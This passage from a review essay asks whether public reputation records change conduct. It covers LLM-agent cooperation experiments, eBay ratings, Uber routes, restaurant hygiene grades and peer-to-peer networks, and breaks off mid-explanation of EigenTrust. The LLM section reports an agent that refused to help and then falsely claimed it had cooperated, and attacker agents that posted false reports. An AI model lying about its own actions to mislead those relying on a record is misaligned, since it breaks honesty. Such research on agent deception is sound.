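In the record conditions, agents played 15 rounds, each with a random partner. They read that there was an 80 percent chance of another round and saw what their partner had done in the last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done. In three other conditions, agents kept the same partner, could let a mediator move for them, or could sign a contract that attached payments to each move. The researchers rescaled average payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection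 and 1 for full cooperation. The single-game figures below are reported payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game, no record | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| New partners with histories | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| New partners with fuller histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
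| Lasting partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On average, partners' histories closed about 48 percent of the gap between a single game and a lasting partnership, close to the roughly 40 percent that Bolton and colleagues found for students' orders. But the histories helped a great deal in the trust game and not at all in the traveller's dilemma.

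Opening moves probably explain some of this. In the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, every model except the two versions of Gemini undercut or kept its point at least half the time. The records therefore looked bad from the start, and an agent that reads about repeated defections has little reason to cooperate.

The comparison with a single game also has a weakness. Agents in a single game have no record and no later rounds, so some of the improvement could come from telling the models that more rounds will follow. The experiment by Bolton and colleagues avoids this problem by using a market of strangers without histories as its comparison.

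The fuller histories lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, even though the theory of standing suggests that they should help. The researchers conclude that the extra information does more harm than good, but most of the loss came from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, which they ran with five combinations of history length and continuation probability, the fuller histories did better in two. It therefore isn't clear that the extra detail generally does harm.

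Contracts worked best because they can make cooperation the better move in the current round. An agent that will receive 3 points for cooperating doesn't have to guess how strangers will treat it later. The agents wrote the contracts themselves and voted on them, and a contract took effect only if every player signed. Outside the laboratory, someone would need the power to collect the payments, while a public record can work as long as others read it.

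### A blank record beat a good one

The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They cooperated least with recent defectors, defecting against them 80 to 100 percent of the time.

Timing may account for part of this. All the agents started together, so partners without a history appeared only in the first round. By the time an agent met a partner who had just cooperated, other players might already have exploited it and made it warier of everyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add new agents halfway through the game and see how established agents treated them.

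The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the reasons the models gave for their moves, including its own. In the record conditions, 58 percent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions or strategy, and reciprocity did not appear as a reason. The models seem to have used the history to predict a stranger's next move rather than to decide what the stranger deserved. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one extra point whatever the partner does, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, even if it can predict the partner's move, unless it is concerned about its own record.

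If established agents treated newcomers better than agents with good records, even an agent with a good record could gain by abandoning it and returning under a new name. Friedman and Resnick's solution to whitewashing requires newcomers to do worse than established members. The agents in *CoopEval* couldn't change their names, so nobody knows whether they would have used this tactic.

### Reading a record and having one

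Each agent in *CoopEval* reads its partner's record while building its own, so the results can't show which of the two changed the agent's conduct. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. In each trial, a model played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. If both cooperated, they got 3 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0.

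The prompt showed the stranger's public score, between −5 and 5, and a short history that matched it. In half the prompts, the researchers told the model that its own move would be recorded for future opponents to see, and in the other half that the move was anonymous. They also ran trials without any information about the stranger.

The experiments compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with instruction-tuned models that mostly answer directly.

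| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-rated strangers, compared with low-rated ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the model's own move goes on record | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cooperation without information about the stranger | 60% | 20% |

These models responded much more to others' records than to having one themselves, which fits the view that records mainly help whoever reads them. But the test of having a record is weaker. A stranger's score can range from very bad to very good, whereas a model's own record matters only to future opponents, whom the prompt mentions but the model never meets within the trial. A model that maximised only its points from that single round would defect every time, whether or not its choice was recorded.

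Self-interest can't easily explain the response to the stranger's score either. With these payoffs, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so a selfish player has more to gain from betraying a well-rated stranger. The models mostly defected less against well-rated strangers, perhaps because they had learned human norms of reciprocity from their training text. The one exception was that, when moves were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4.

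For comparison, having a public score raised helping by 37 percentage points among the students in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment. Those students kept their scores for 40 rounds and experienced the consequences, so the difference between them and the language-model agents may come from the experimental design as much as from the players.

Jung and colleagues tested only five models, all small and free for anyone to download, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The averages may also hide large differences between models. In another of their tests, models played 30 rounds with either a generous or an exploitative partner. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous partner, but for Olmo-3-7B, also a reasoning model, the difference was only 2 points.

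Qwen3-8B did better in that test when the prompt included a short reminder that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total score. The difference grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model. Jung and colleagues describe it as a reminder about future reputations, but it mentions only the total score. They report its effects for repeated partners and for groups. It is not yet known whether such a reminder would make a model respond more strongly to having its moves recorded.

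### Two earlier societies of agents

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play the donation game with copies of themselves. According to *CoopEval*, donors saw only information about the recipient from the last round and about earlier partners from rounds before that. Cooperation could emerge as the population of agents evolved, but Zhu and colleagues note that it depended on favourable starting conditions. The game had a fixed end, so any cooperation must have come from something other than selfish calculation.

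*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that gives agents more control over whom they deal with. Zhu and colleagues explain that its agents score each other after meetings and gossip, and use the scores to decide which connections to keep. Cooperative agents can then prosper by cutting off the others, which is a selection effect. Ren and colleagues also included some altruistic agents from the start. For both reasons, a rise in cooperation in such a network would not show that a public reputation had made selfish agents behave better.

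### When recipients can talk

Zhu and colleagues designed an experiment in which nine agents running on the same model play the donation game for 36 rounds. There are no altruists, and agents cannot choose their partners. Each pair meets once, and every agent is a donor four times and a recipient four times. Helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. The prompt describes the agent as selfish, far-sighted and rational, and the game as never-ending.

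In some groups, the recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors can read all earlier messages. In the other groups, nobody posts anything, and donors read in the prompt that no one else will see their choice.

The researchers also varied the discount factor, γ, in the prompt. With these payoffs, a public record can sustain cooperation among selfish players only if γ is at least 0.2. The table gives the percentage of turns on which donors helped, averaged over five runs. The groups without messages and those with a known last round used γ = 0.99.

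| Model | No messages | Messages, γ = 0.99 | Messages, γ = 0.5 | Messages, γ = 0.1 | Messages, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 |
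| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Average | 6 | 86 | 66 | 32 | 19 |

Public messages raised the average from 6 to 86 percent. A selection effect can't explain the increase, because the program chose the partners and every agent in a group used the same model.

However, donors learn from the messages both how recipients have behaved and that others will hear about their own choice. Changing γ helps to separate these effects, because it changes only how much the future matters, and donors can read the same kinds of message at every value. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode and o4-mini helped when the future was valuable enough to justify it, and almost never otherwise. They also stopped helping when the game had a known end. DeepSeek gave reasons that matched its behaviour, writing at γ = 0.1 that the expected loss from a damaged reputation was smaller than the immediate gain from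 refusing.

This is good evidence that some models with fixed weights can anticipate a penalty and act to avoid it. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, helped almost every time, even when the future hardly mattered or the game was about to end, so its high score with messages is not evidence of careful calculation.

The prompt supplied much of the reasoning these agents needed to take reputation into account. It included a statement to donors that the recipient's message would stay on a permanent log and might affect how others treated them, and a number for how much to value the future. An agent in a real market might receive neither.

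Zhu and colleagues found similar but smaller gains in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players decided at the same time whether to help each other. Messages raised average cooperation in this game from 12 to 65 percent.

They also built a market in which buyers review sellers, using the same payoffs as the example from Cripps and colleagues. Across the eight models, reviews raised the average share of high-quality products from about 20 to 68 percent. In groups of DeepSeek reasoning agents, the share rose from 11 to 99 percent, and purchases of the more expensive customised product rose from 8 to 95 percent. With o4-mini, sellers already chose high quality 82 percent of the time without reviews, and reviews left this almost unchanged, but buyers chose the customised product 72 percent of the time instead of 27.

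### False messages and bare signals

The recipients sometimes lied or made mistakes. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help, and one Qwen agent condemned a donor who had helped. The high averages in the table include such cases.

Zhu and colleagues then added agents programmed to cause trouble. One always refused to help and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another test, two attackers refused to help anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the reports with their own experience and so still earned more than the attackers.

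The agents helped less often when donors could post reports about themselves, with the average rate falling from 86 to 58 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning agents still helped every time and always told the truth, but Llama's rate fell from 94 to 15 percent, Kimi's from 73 to 22 and Qwen's from 69 to zero. One Qwen agent decided to refuse help and then claim it had cooperated. It reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so other agents might not know whom to believe. Recipients could still contradict such lies, so the experiment shows that a ledger can influence behaviour much less when some models merely think they can mislead its readers.

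The researchers also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. When the prompt didn't say what the digits meant, average helping fell to 43 percent. When every agent knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, it was 77 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace written messages, but most of the loss came from the lack of an agreed meaning. With an agreed meaning, four models did at least as well as with written messages. The other four did worse, but some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only five runs each and results varied widely between runs.

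Some models were also very sensitive to prompt changes unrelated to the record. The original agents reviewed their past choices after each round and stored their reflections. Without this step, Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether, while Gemini's rate of helping rose from 60 to 98 percent. Removing the prompt's short explanation of how to find an equilibrium lowered Llama's rate from 94 to 58 percent and raised Gemini's from 60 to 91. DeepSeek's reasoning mode, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini stayed above 95 percent throughout. The other models' results are therefore a poor guide to their behaviour under a different prompt.

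### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues found 86 percent cooperation with their default settings, while showing agents their partners' histories in *CoopEval* produced an average score of only 0.32. Part of this gap comes from the choice of games. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, the score is equivalent to the share of cooperative moves, with later rounds counting for less, and that share was 41 percent. The closest match in Zhu and colleagues' study is the simultaneous game, where cooperation was 65 percent. Comparing these two games narrows the gap from 54 points to 24.

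The remaining differences between the two experiments are considerable:

| | *CoopEval*, prisoner's dilemma | Zhu and colleagues, donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of cooperation relative to its cost | 2 | 5 |
| Future | 80% chance of another round | Endless, γ = 0.99 |
| Record | List of moves and points | Written judgements |
| How far back the record goes | Three rounds | Whole game |
| Agent's own memory | Its last three rounds | All its rounds, with reflections |
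| Names of the moves | A0 and A1 | Cooperate and defect |
| Description of the agent's aim | Maximise total points | Selfish, far-sighted and rational |
| Group | Different models | One model |

Future cooperation is worth far more to an agent in the donation game than in *CoopEval*. An agent in *CoopEval* gains 1 point by defecting. It loses 4 points' worth of future cooperation if everyone permanently stops cooperating with it, and about 2 if the others punish the defection only while it remains visible. In the donation game, a donor saves 1 point and loses about 200, by the formula for a clean record given earlier.

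Longer games may help some models and confuse others, but they don't seem to account for most of the gap. At γ = 0.5, a donor who refuses loses only 3 points, yet average helping was still 66 percent. In *CoopEval*, when agents saw only their partners' histories, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 percent lowered cooperation from 54 to 32 percent. The paper calls this result counterintuitive and does not explain it.

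Memory is not a convincing explanation either. Extending the visible history from two rounds to four lowered cooperation in the same game from 49 to 42 percent. The researchers suggest that models handle long histories poorly. Agents in the donation game could read a log of every message and still cooperated more.

The form of the record may matter more than its length. Readers of a list of moves must decide for themselves whether a defection was selfish or a fair response to an earlier defection by the other player. A message gives them a judgement, and the experiment with digits suggests that even a very short judgement works for many models if everyone agrees on its meaning. The fuller histories in *CoopEval* gave readers more of the information they needed to judge for themselves, but didn't raise cooperation. So a ledger for software agents might work better if it published a simple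 verdict under a known rule instead of the raw history. The danger is that everyone would then depend on whoever issues the verdict.

The composition of the group probably matters too. When all the agents use one model, they tend to interpret a record in the same way. In a mixed group, a few defectors can damage other agents' records, because anyone who defects in response also gets a bad mark. Jung and colleagues found that composition can affect behaviour even without individual records. They instructed two agents in a group of five to always cooperate. Compared with groups without such agents, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were instruction-tuned models.

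Wording could also contribute. "Cooperate" and "defect" carry a moral meaning that "A0" and "A1" don't, and calling an agent far-sighted may work like the reminder that helped Qwen3-8B. The explanation of equilibrium is a less likely cause, since removing it lowered average helping only from 86 to 83 percent. The effect of model choice is harder to assess because the two experiments used different models.

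### An experiment to find the cause

Researchers could start from the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, keeping its payoffs and its 80 percent chance of another round, and vary two features independently. Half the groups would see a list of past moves, and the other half would see a verdict from each agent's earlier partners. Within each half, some groups would use a single model and others a mixture. All four conditions would need to use the same models, the same wording and equally long histories.

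If verdicts raised cooperation in both kinds of group, the form of the record would explain at least part of the gap. If cooperation rose only when all the agents used the same model, a more likely explanation would be that the agents read the record in the same way. Once these effects were clear, the researchers could repeat the test with the moves renamed "cooperate" and "defect".

This design would still combine the effect of reading records with the effect of having one. To separate them, the researchers could borrow from Engelmann and Fischbacher and give each agent a public record for only half the game. Throughout the game, each agent would see the others' records and be told whether it had one itself. The difference in agents' behaviour between the two halves would measure the discipline effect directly, provided that half the agents started with a record and half without. The newest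 models in the existing experiments date from 2025, so the test should also include more recent ones.

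## Evidence from online markets

In online markets, sellers' records come from customers, who may give feedback carelessly, unfairly or not at all. Researchers have tested whether buyers pay attention to these records and whether sellers behave better because of them.

### What buyers pay for a good record

Sellers with better ratings usually get higher prices, but they also tend to have clearer descriptions and more appealing stock. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one dealer sell postcards under several names. The dealer, co-author John Swanson, had an established account with 2,000 positive ratings. He put together 200 pairs of postcard lots, similar in subject and value, and a random draw assigned one lot in each pair to this account and the other to one of seven new ones. Both lots had the same minimum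 bid, and they went on sale two weeks apart so that bidders wouldn't notice the experiment.

In the 198 usable pairs, the established account did better 81 times and a new account 58 times. The other 59 were ties, mostly because neither lot sold. The established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 percent. After accounting for unsold lots, the researchers estimated a premium of 8.1 percent for the established account, or $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 18 percent.

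Some of the premium may come from bidders' own experience with the seller instead of the public record. People who had already left feedback for Swanson's usual account made up 24 percent of its bidders, counting each bidder once per lot, but 11 percent of the new accounts' bidders. The researchers can't rule out that these earlier customers account for some or all of the premium.

Honesty may not be more profitable than cheating, even if the whole premium comes from the record. A seller who takes the money for a typical lot and ships nothing keeps cards worth about $15, as much as the premium on twelve honest sales. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if a complaint costs the seller at least twelve premiums.

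A second experiment by Resnick and colleagues suggests that one or two complaints may have little effect on a new seller's sales. They bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings, saying that the item was in worse condition than listed or did not match its description. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots, one lot in each pair from an account with complaints and the other from a new account without any. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16. When lots sold, the complaints did not lower the price.

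A sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. But the researchers think that most buyers never saw the complaints, because eBay's listings showed only a net score, positive ratings minus negative ones, and buyers had to click through for details. Those who did click may have distrusted complaints from accounts that had no feedback of their own.

Resnick and colleagues also examined eBay sales from one day in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for those with one earlier neutral or negative rating. Such a rating was therefore a useful warning to buyers, but the display made it easy to miss.

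### After the first complaint

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, reconstructed the histories of eBay sellers and found a much larger response. On average, a seller's weekly sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. If those rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would reach 163 without the negative rating and fall to 43 with it.

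The way eBay displayed ratings may partly explain the difference from the postcard experiment. According to Resnick and colleagues, an early version of the same work found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to show it in 2003. The histories are also weaker evidence of cause and effect, because nobody assigned the complaints at random. A seller losing interest in the business might pack carelessly and also list fewer items, and sales would then fall even if no buyer read the complaint.

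Cabral and Hortacsu found that later complaints about a seller arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage to sales. If losing customers made sellers more careful, later complaints should have taken longer to arrive. One explanation is that these sellers had been careful to protect a clean record and relaxed once they had less to lose. In that case, the record would discipline sellers only until it was spoiled. However, a lasting problem, such as a worse supplier, would also produce a run of complaints.

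Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers about to leave received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The theory predicts this decline, and the students in Bolton and colleagues' experiment also stopped shipping near the end. But complaints can also drive sellers out, so the decline may have caused them to leave rather than resulted from their plans to leave.

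### A more honest record

Researchers can learn more from a rule change that affects all sellers at once. Until May 2008, an eBay seller could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one, which discouraged buyers from complaining. eBay then let sellers leave only positive ratings. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied whether sellers behaved better once buyers could criticise them without retaliation.

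Answering this required a measure of conduct that the new rule did not affect. eBay's *detailed seller ratings*, introduced a year earlier, worked the same way before and after May 2008. They let buyers anonymously give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only a seller's average over the past twelve months, so sellers could not tell who had marked them down.

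Klein and colleagues sampled eBay users who were offering laptops, music players, model trains, trading cards or food and wine in May 2007, and followed nearly 15,000 of them until July 2009. They had detailed ratings for only 5,224 sellers, because eBay hid these ratings for anyone who had received fewer than ten in the past year.

A twelve-month average responds slowly. If every seller improved overnight, the published scores would climb for a year as new ratings replaced old ones. The researchers therefore estimated

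seller's published score = seller's usual score + β × share of the year's ratings received after the change.

For example, if 60 percent of a seller's ratings came after the change, its average should have risen by 60 percent of β. Because each seller has its own "usual score", β measures how much the same sellers improved, and it doesn't rise just because bad sellers leave.

The estimate of β was 0.058 stars, which raised the average score from 4.706 to 4.764. Because nearly all scores were close to five, this increase was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.090 stars and those above it by 0.032. Most of the improvement came within the first five months.

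The monthly exit rate was about 1.2 percent before the change and did not rise significantly afterwards, even among low-rated sellers. Low-rated sellers were more likely to leave both before and after the change, and a third of them had left by May 2009, compared with 18 percent of high-rated sellers. Klein and colleagues conclude that bad sellers found it cheaper to improve than to quit. In a sample of 470 earlier complaints, 43 percent mentioned poor communication and 12 percent slow shipping, which sellers can correct at little expense. But 38 percent came from buyers who never received their item, and it is less clear that sellers could fix this cheaply.

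This design meets most of the requirements for separating discipline from selection, but it lacks a comparison group, since the rule applied to every seller. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this and check other explanations instead:

- If buyers had simply become more generous over time, scores should already have been rising, but there was hardly any trend before May 2008.
- If buyers had moved their complaints from the anonymous ratings to the ordinary ones, they should have left fewer anonymous ratings for each ordinary one, but they left slightly more.
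- If low-rated sellers had merely had a run of bad luck, their scores should have recovered anyway. The researchers also grouped sellers by their scores in August 2007, and the low-rated group still improved only after the rule changed.

They also considered other changes at eBay and in the wider economy, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result.

### The same rule change with a different answer

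Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard: An Empirical Study*, examined the same rule change and attributed 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to selection. Their much richer data covered every transaction in eBay's Electronics category from July 2007 to July 2009, including disputes that buyers had taken to eBay. After the change, low detailed ratings fell by 19 percent, disputes by 17 percent and negative feedback by 50 percent, even though the new rule had made negative feedback safer to leave.

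The method starts with the share of transactions that go wrong across the whole market, which is the sum of each seller's failure rate multiplied by its market share. It measures discipline by changing only the failure rates, and selection by changing only the market shares.

The answer depends on which changes first. In the earlier example of ten sellers, discipline and selection together added 84 parcels that arrived as described. If orders move first, selection accounts for 60 of the extra parcels, or 71 percent. If the careless sellers improve first, discipline accounts for 60 and selection for only 24, or 29 percent. Moving orders away from careless sellers does less good once they have become more careful. Hui and colleagues therefore report both versions:

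| Measure of bad service | Share due to selection if conduct changes first | Share due to selection if orders move first |
|---|---|---|
| Low detailed ratings | 75% | 77% |
| Negative or neutral feedback | 60% | 49% |
| Complaints | 70% | 60% |

Hui and colleagues give two reasons why Klein and colleagues found no selection. First, sellers who had been active for a year before the change were less likely to quit than newer ones. Second, low-rated sellers can lose business without leaving altogether. Many people who stop selling professionally still sell an old phone now and then, so counting only closed accounts misses their decline. When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, they attributed 48 to 58 percent of the improvement to selection.

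The second reason is less persuasive than it looks, because Klein and colleagues did examine sellers' activity, measured by the number of detailed ratings each received. High-rated sellers were already gaining on low-rated ones by about 0.8 monthly ratings every month in early 2008, and by about 0.7 after the rule change. So the new rule doesn't seem to have sped up the shift of business to better sellers. A method that compares market shares before and after the change attributes this whole shift to the change.

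Hui and colleagues partly answer this objection. They projected each seller's sales and quality from its past trend and compared the projections with the actual figures. Selection still accounted for more than 60 percent of the improvement. They also found that sellers who had retaliated against buyers lost more business afterwards than such sellers had before.

Their evidence on sellers leaving is less stable. The estimated rise in the exit rate was 16.5 percent under one definition of leaving and 1.6 percent under another. The definitions differed only in whether a seller had to be inactive for three months or six.

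Their estimates of how much individual sellers improved also depend heavily on how they treat the underlying trend. These are the estimated changes in the number of low detailed ratings per seller per month, for a given number of sales:

| | Without a time trend | With a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers together | −0.015 | −0.114 |
| Each seller compared with itself | −0.105 | −0.032 |

With a time trend, comparing each seller with itself removes about 70 percent of the estimated improvement, as we would expect if selection caused most of it. Without the trend, the same comparison makes the estimate seven times larger. The data therefore can't show precisely how much of the improvement came from discipline and how much from selection. But the same sellers did better after the change with or without the trend, as they did in the study by Klein and colleagues, so both papers provide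 evidence of discipline.

Differences between the two samples may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Klein and colleagues could measure conduct only for sellers with at least ten detailed ratings in a year, who had a business worth protecting. Hui and colleagues included every seller in Electronics, however small or short-lived. An established seller probably has more reason to improve its service than someone who sells a few items and can easily stop.

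Both studies also rely on buyers' opinions, and fewer buyers were giving them. In Electronics, the share of transactions with buyer feedback fell from 68 to 62 percent. If dissatisfied buyers were the ones who stopped leaving feedback, ratings would have improved even if the service had not. The fall in disputes and buyers' later behaviour are therefore valuable evidence. Hui and colleagues found that buyers became about 5 percentage points less likely to stay away from eBay for six months after a purchase, a measure that doesn't require buyers to report anything.

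### Customers who leave the whole market

A buyer who has a bad experience may stop using the platform, and then honest sellers lose a customer too. Suppose a seller saves $3 by packing a vase badly, and the buyer, who would have brought other sellers $40 in profit, never returns. The careless seller may lose a few dollars in future business, but the other sellers lose the $40. Economists call a cost that falls on others an *externality*. Even an accurate public record gives each seller too little reason to be careful, because it affects only that seller's own sales.

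Nosko and Tadelis (2015) made this argument in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, using data from eBay. They also explain that individual ratings miss much of the harm because unhappy buyers often leave without rating anyone. Hui and colleagues found the same pattern. Buyers who had not filed a dispute were about 13 percentage points more likely to disappear for six months than those who had. Many of the buyers who didn't file may have wanted only one item, but a platform can't assume that buyers who don't complain are satisfied.

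Nosko and Tadelis therefore proposed counting silence against a seller. Their measure, *effective percent positive*, divides positive ratings by all transactions, whereas the usual percentage divides them by ratings alone. For example, two sellers might each complete 1,000 sales and have 99 percent positive ratings:

| | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | No rating | Usual percentage | Effective percent positive |
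|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 792 | 8 | 200 | 99% | 79.2% |
| Seller B | 495 | 5 | 500 | 99% | 49.5% |

Two sellers can have the same percentage of positive ratings even if one seller's customers were much more likely to leave no rating. The effective percentage accounts for this by dividing positive ratings by all transactions. In a randomised experiment, eBay gave sellers with a high effective percentage more prominence in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return. eBay produced this selection effect by changing which sellers buyers saw. The buyers didn't need to know that the new measure existed, and the experiment doesn't show that any seller became more careful.

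Publishing the measure could push sellers to improve their service, but they might pester buyers for ratings instead. It also penalises sellers whose customers leave few ratings for reasons other than poor service, such as those who sell mainly to newcomers.

### Drivers on the meter

Conduct is easier to measure when it is recorded in a way that doesn't depend on customers' opinions. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2018) uses drivers' routes to compare Uber drivers with taxi drivers in New York. It matches trips with the same start, destination and time, so that the best route is the same for both drivers.

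On metered airport trips, taxi drivers' routes were about 8 percent longer on average, and the difference was larger for out-of-town passengers. It disappeared on flat-fare airport trips, where a detour earns a taxi driver nothing. Differences in skill or navigation equipment can't easily explain this pattern, because they should affect flat-fare trips too. Taxi drivers seem to have taken detours when a longer route earned them more and the passenger was unlikely to notice.

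This is good evidence that something about Uber restrains drivers, but the public rating is only one possible cause. Uber also tracks every route, gives passengers an easy way to complain and can remove a driver. Passengers usually accept whichever driver the app assigns, so a driver with a poor rating has less to fear from them than from the company. To isolate the rating's effect, researchers would need to hide ratings from some passengers while Uber continued to track and remove drivers.

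### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Public grades for restaurants were long the standard example of a record that improves conduct. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) concluded that restaurants became cleaner in response, and Klein and colleagues cite this as evidence that disclosure improves quality. The most important evidence was that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Inspection scores were weaker evidence because they could also rise if inspectors became more lenient.

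In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence that restaurant grading reduced illness. They added more hospital data and data on illnesses that doctors must report by law, and found that the fall in illness could not be attributed to grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced. Illness was therefore unusually high at the start of the comparison and would have fallen even without the grades.

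A *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there should be none, confirmed the problem. The original method produced similar "effects" in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

The re-examination removes the best evidence that the grades prevented illness, but it doesn't prove that restaurants ignored them. Some may have cleaned their kitchens in ways that rarely affect hospital admissions. The re-examination also exposes a weakness that the eBay studies share. They too compare the periods before and after a rule change, so an event that coincides with the change can look like its effect. Klein and colleagues had no market without the new rule in which to run a similar test.

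### Records backed by the power to exclude

The postcard experiment is the clearest causal evidence that buyers respond to a seller's account, although it can't fully separate the effect of the public record from that of customers' memories. According to Resnick and colleagues, eBay pursued fraud but imposed no other penalties on sellers with bad reputations at the time, so any premium came from the bidders.

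The best evidence on sellers' own conduct is the improvement that Klein and colleagues measured among the same sellers. It is reasonable to infer that the rule change caused this improvement, because the improvement began with the change and survived their checks, but the inference is less secure than one from a randomised experiment. The platform's own influence is also harder to separate out, because eBay introduced discounts for its high-volume "power sellers" and changed how it displayed listings during the same period. Klein and colleagues conclude that neither is likely to explain the improvement.

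Comparing high- and low-rated sellers gives a rough test of whether fear of removal caused the improvement. Sellers with above-average scores have little reason to worry about removal, yet they also improved, by 0.032 stars. Low-rated sellers improved more, but that result is harder to interpret. They had more to fear from removal, but they also had more room to improve and more complaints that could drive customers away.

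The Uber study measured the combined effect of ratings, tracking and possible removal, so it gives no estimate for ratings alone. By contrast, health inspectors could close a dirty restaurant kitchen both before and after grades were introduced. The threat of closure therefore can't by itself explain a change that occurred when grading began, although it may have made restaurants take a bad grade more seriously.

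A platform can also act on information that customers overlook. The bidders in the postcard experiment seem to have missed complaints that were one click away, but a platform's software can count every complaint and suspend the seller automatically.

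## Evidence from peer-to-peer networks

A peer-to-peer network lets people copy files directly from each other's computers instead of from a company's server. Each computer, or *peer*, can both download and upload files. Uploading uses the owner's internet connection and benefits someone else, usually a stranger, so it resembles a donation in the donation game. Software can also count every byte transferred, so some of these networks have a record that doesn't depend on customers' opinions.

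### Sharing without a record

Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, had no central server and kept no record of who had shared what. For *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) monitored the network for 24 hours that August and counted 33,335 peers. About two-thirds of them offered no files. The top 1 percent of peers offered 37 percent of all files, and the top 1 percent of sharers sent nearly half the answers to search requests. Many of the other sharers offered files that nobody seemed to want.

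Taking from a common resource without contributing is called *free riding*, and Adar and Huberman warned that it could make Gnutella collapse. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, updated the analysis and found that the network's performance was getting worse. But Gnutella had not collapsed, and it more than tripled in size in the eleven months to February 2005, to about 1.3 million peers. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* offers a model in which such networks work well despite a great deal of free riding. A network may therefore survive without a public record of its peers' behaviour, though perhaps it would work better with one.

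Counting uploads doesn't guarantee useful contributions. Adar and Huberman recall dial-up bulletin boards that required users to upload something before they could download. Users met the requirement with bad artwork and files of random text.

KaZaA, a rival of Gnutella, gave each user a "participation level" based on how much they had uploaded and downloaded. Users with high levels got priority when several people wanted the same file. But each user's own computer calculated the level, and other peers accepted it without checking. An unofficial version of the program, KaZaA Lite, always reported the highest level. Its users got priority without sharing anything, so a high score was no longer evidence that someone had contributed.

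### How EigenTrust works

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring each peer on other peers' experiences with it. The main concern was malicious peers that answer requests with fake or damaged files.

Each peer i rates every peer j it has downloaded from. The local rating, s_ij, is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones.

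Second, the algorithm replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each rating by the total that the rater has given out:

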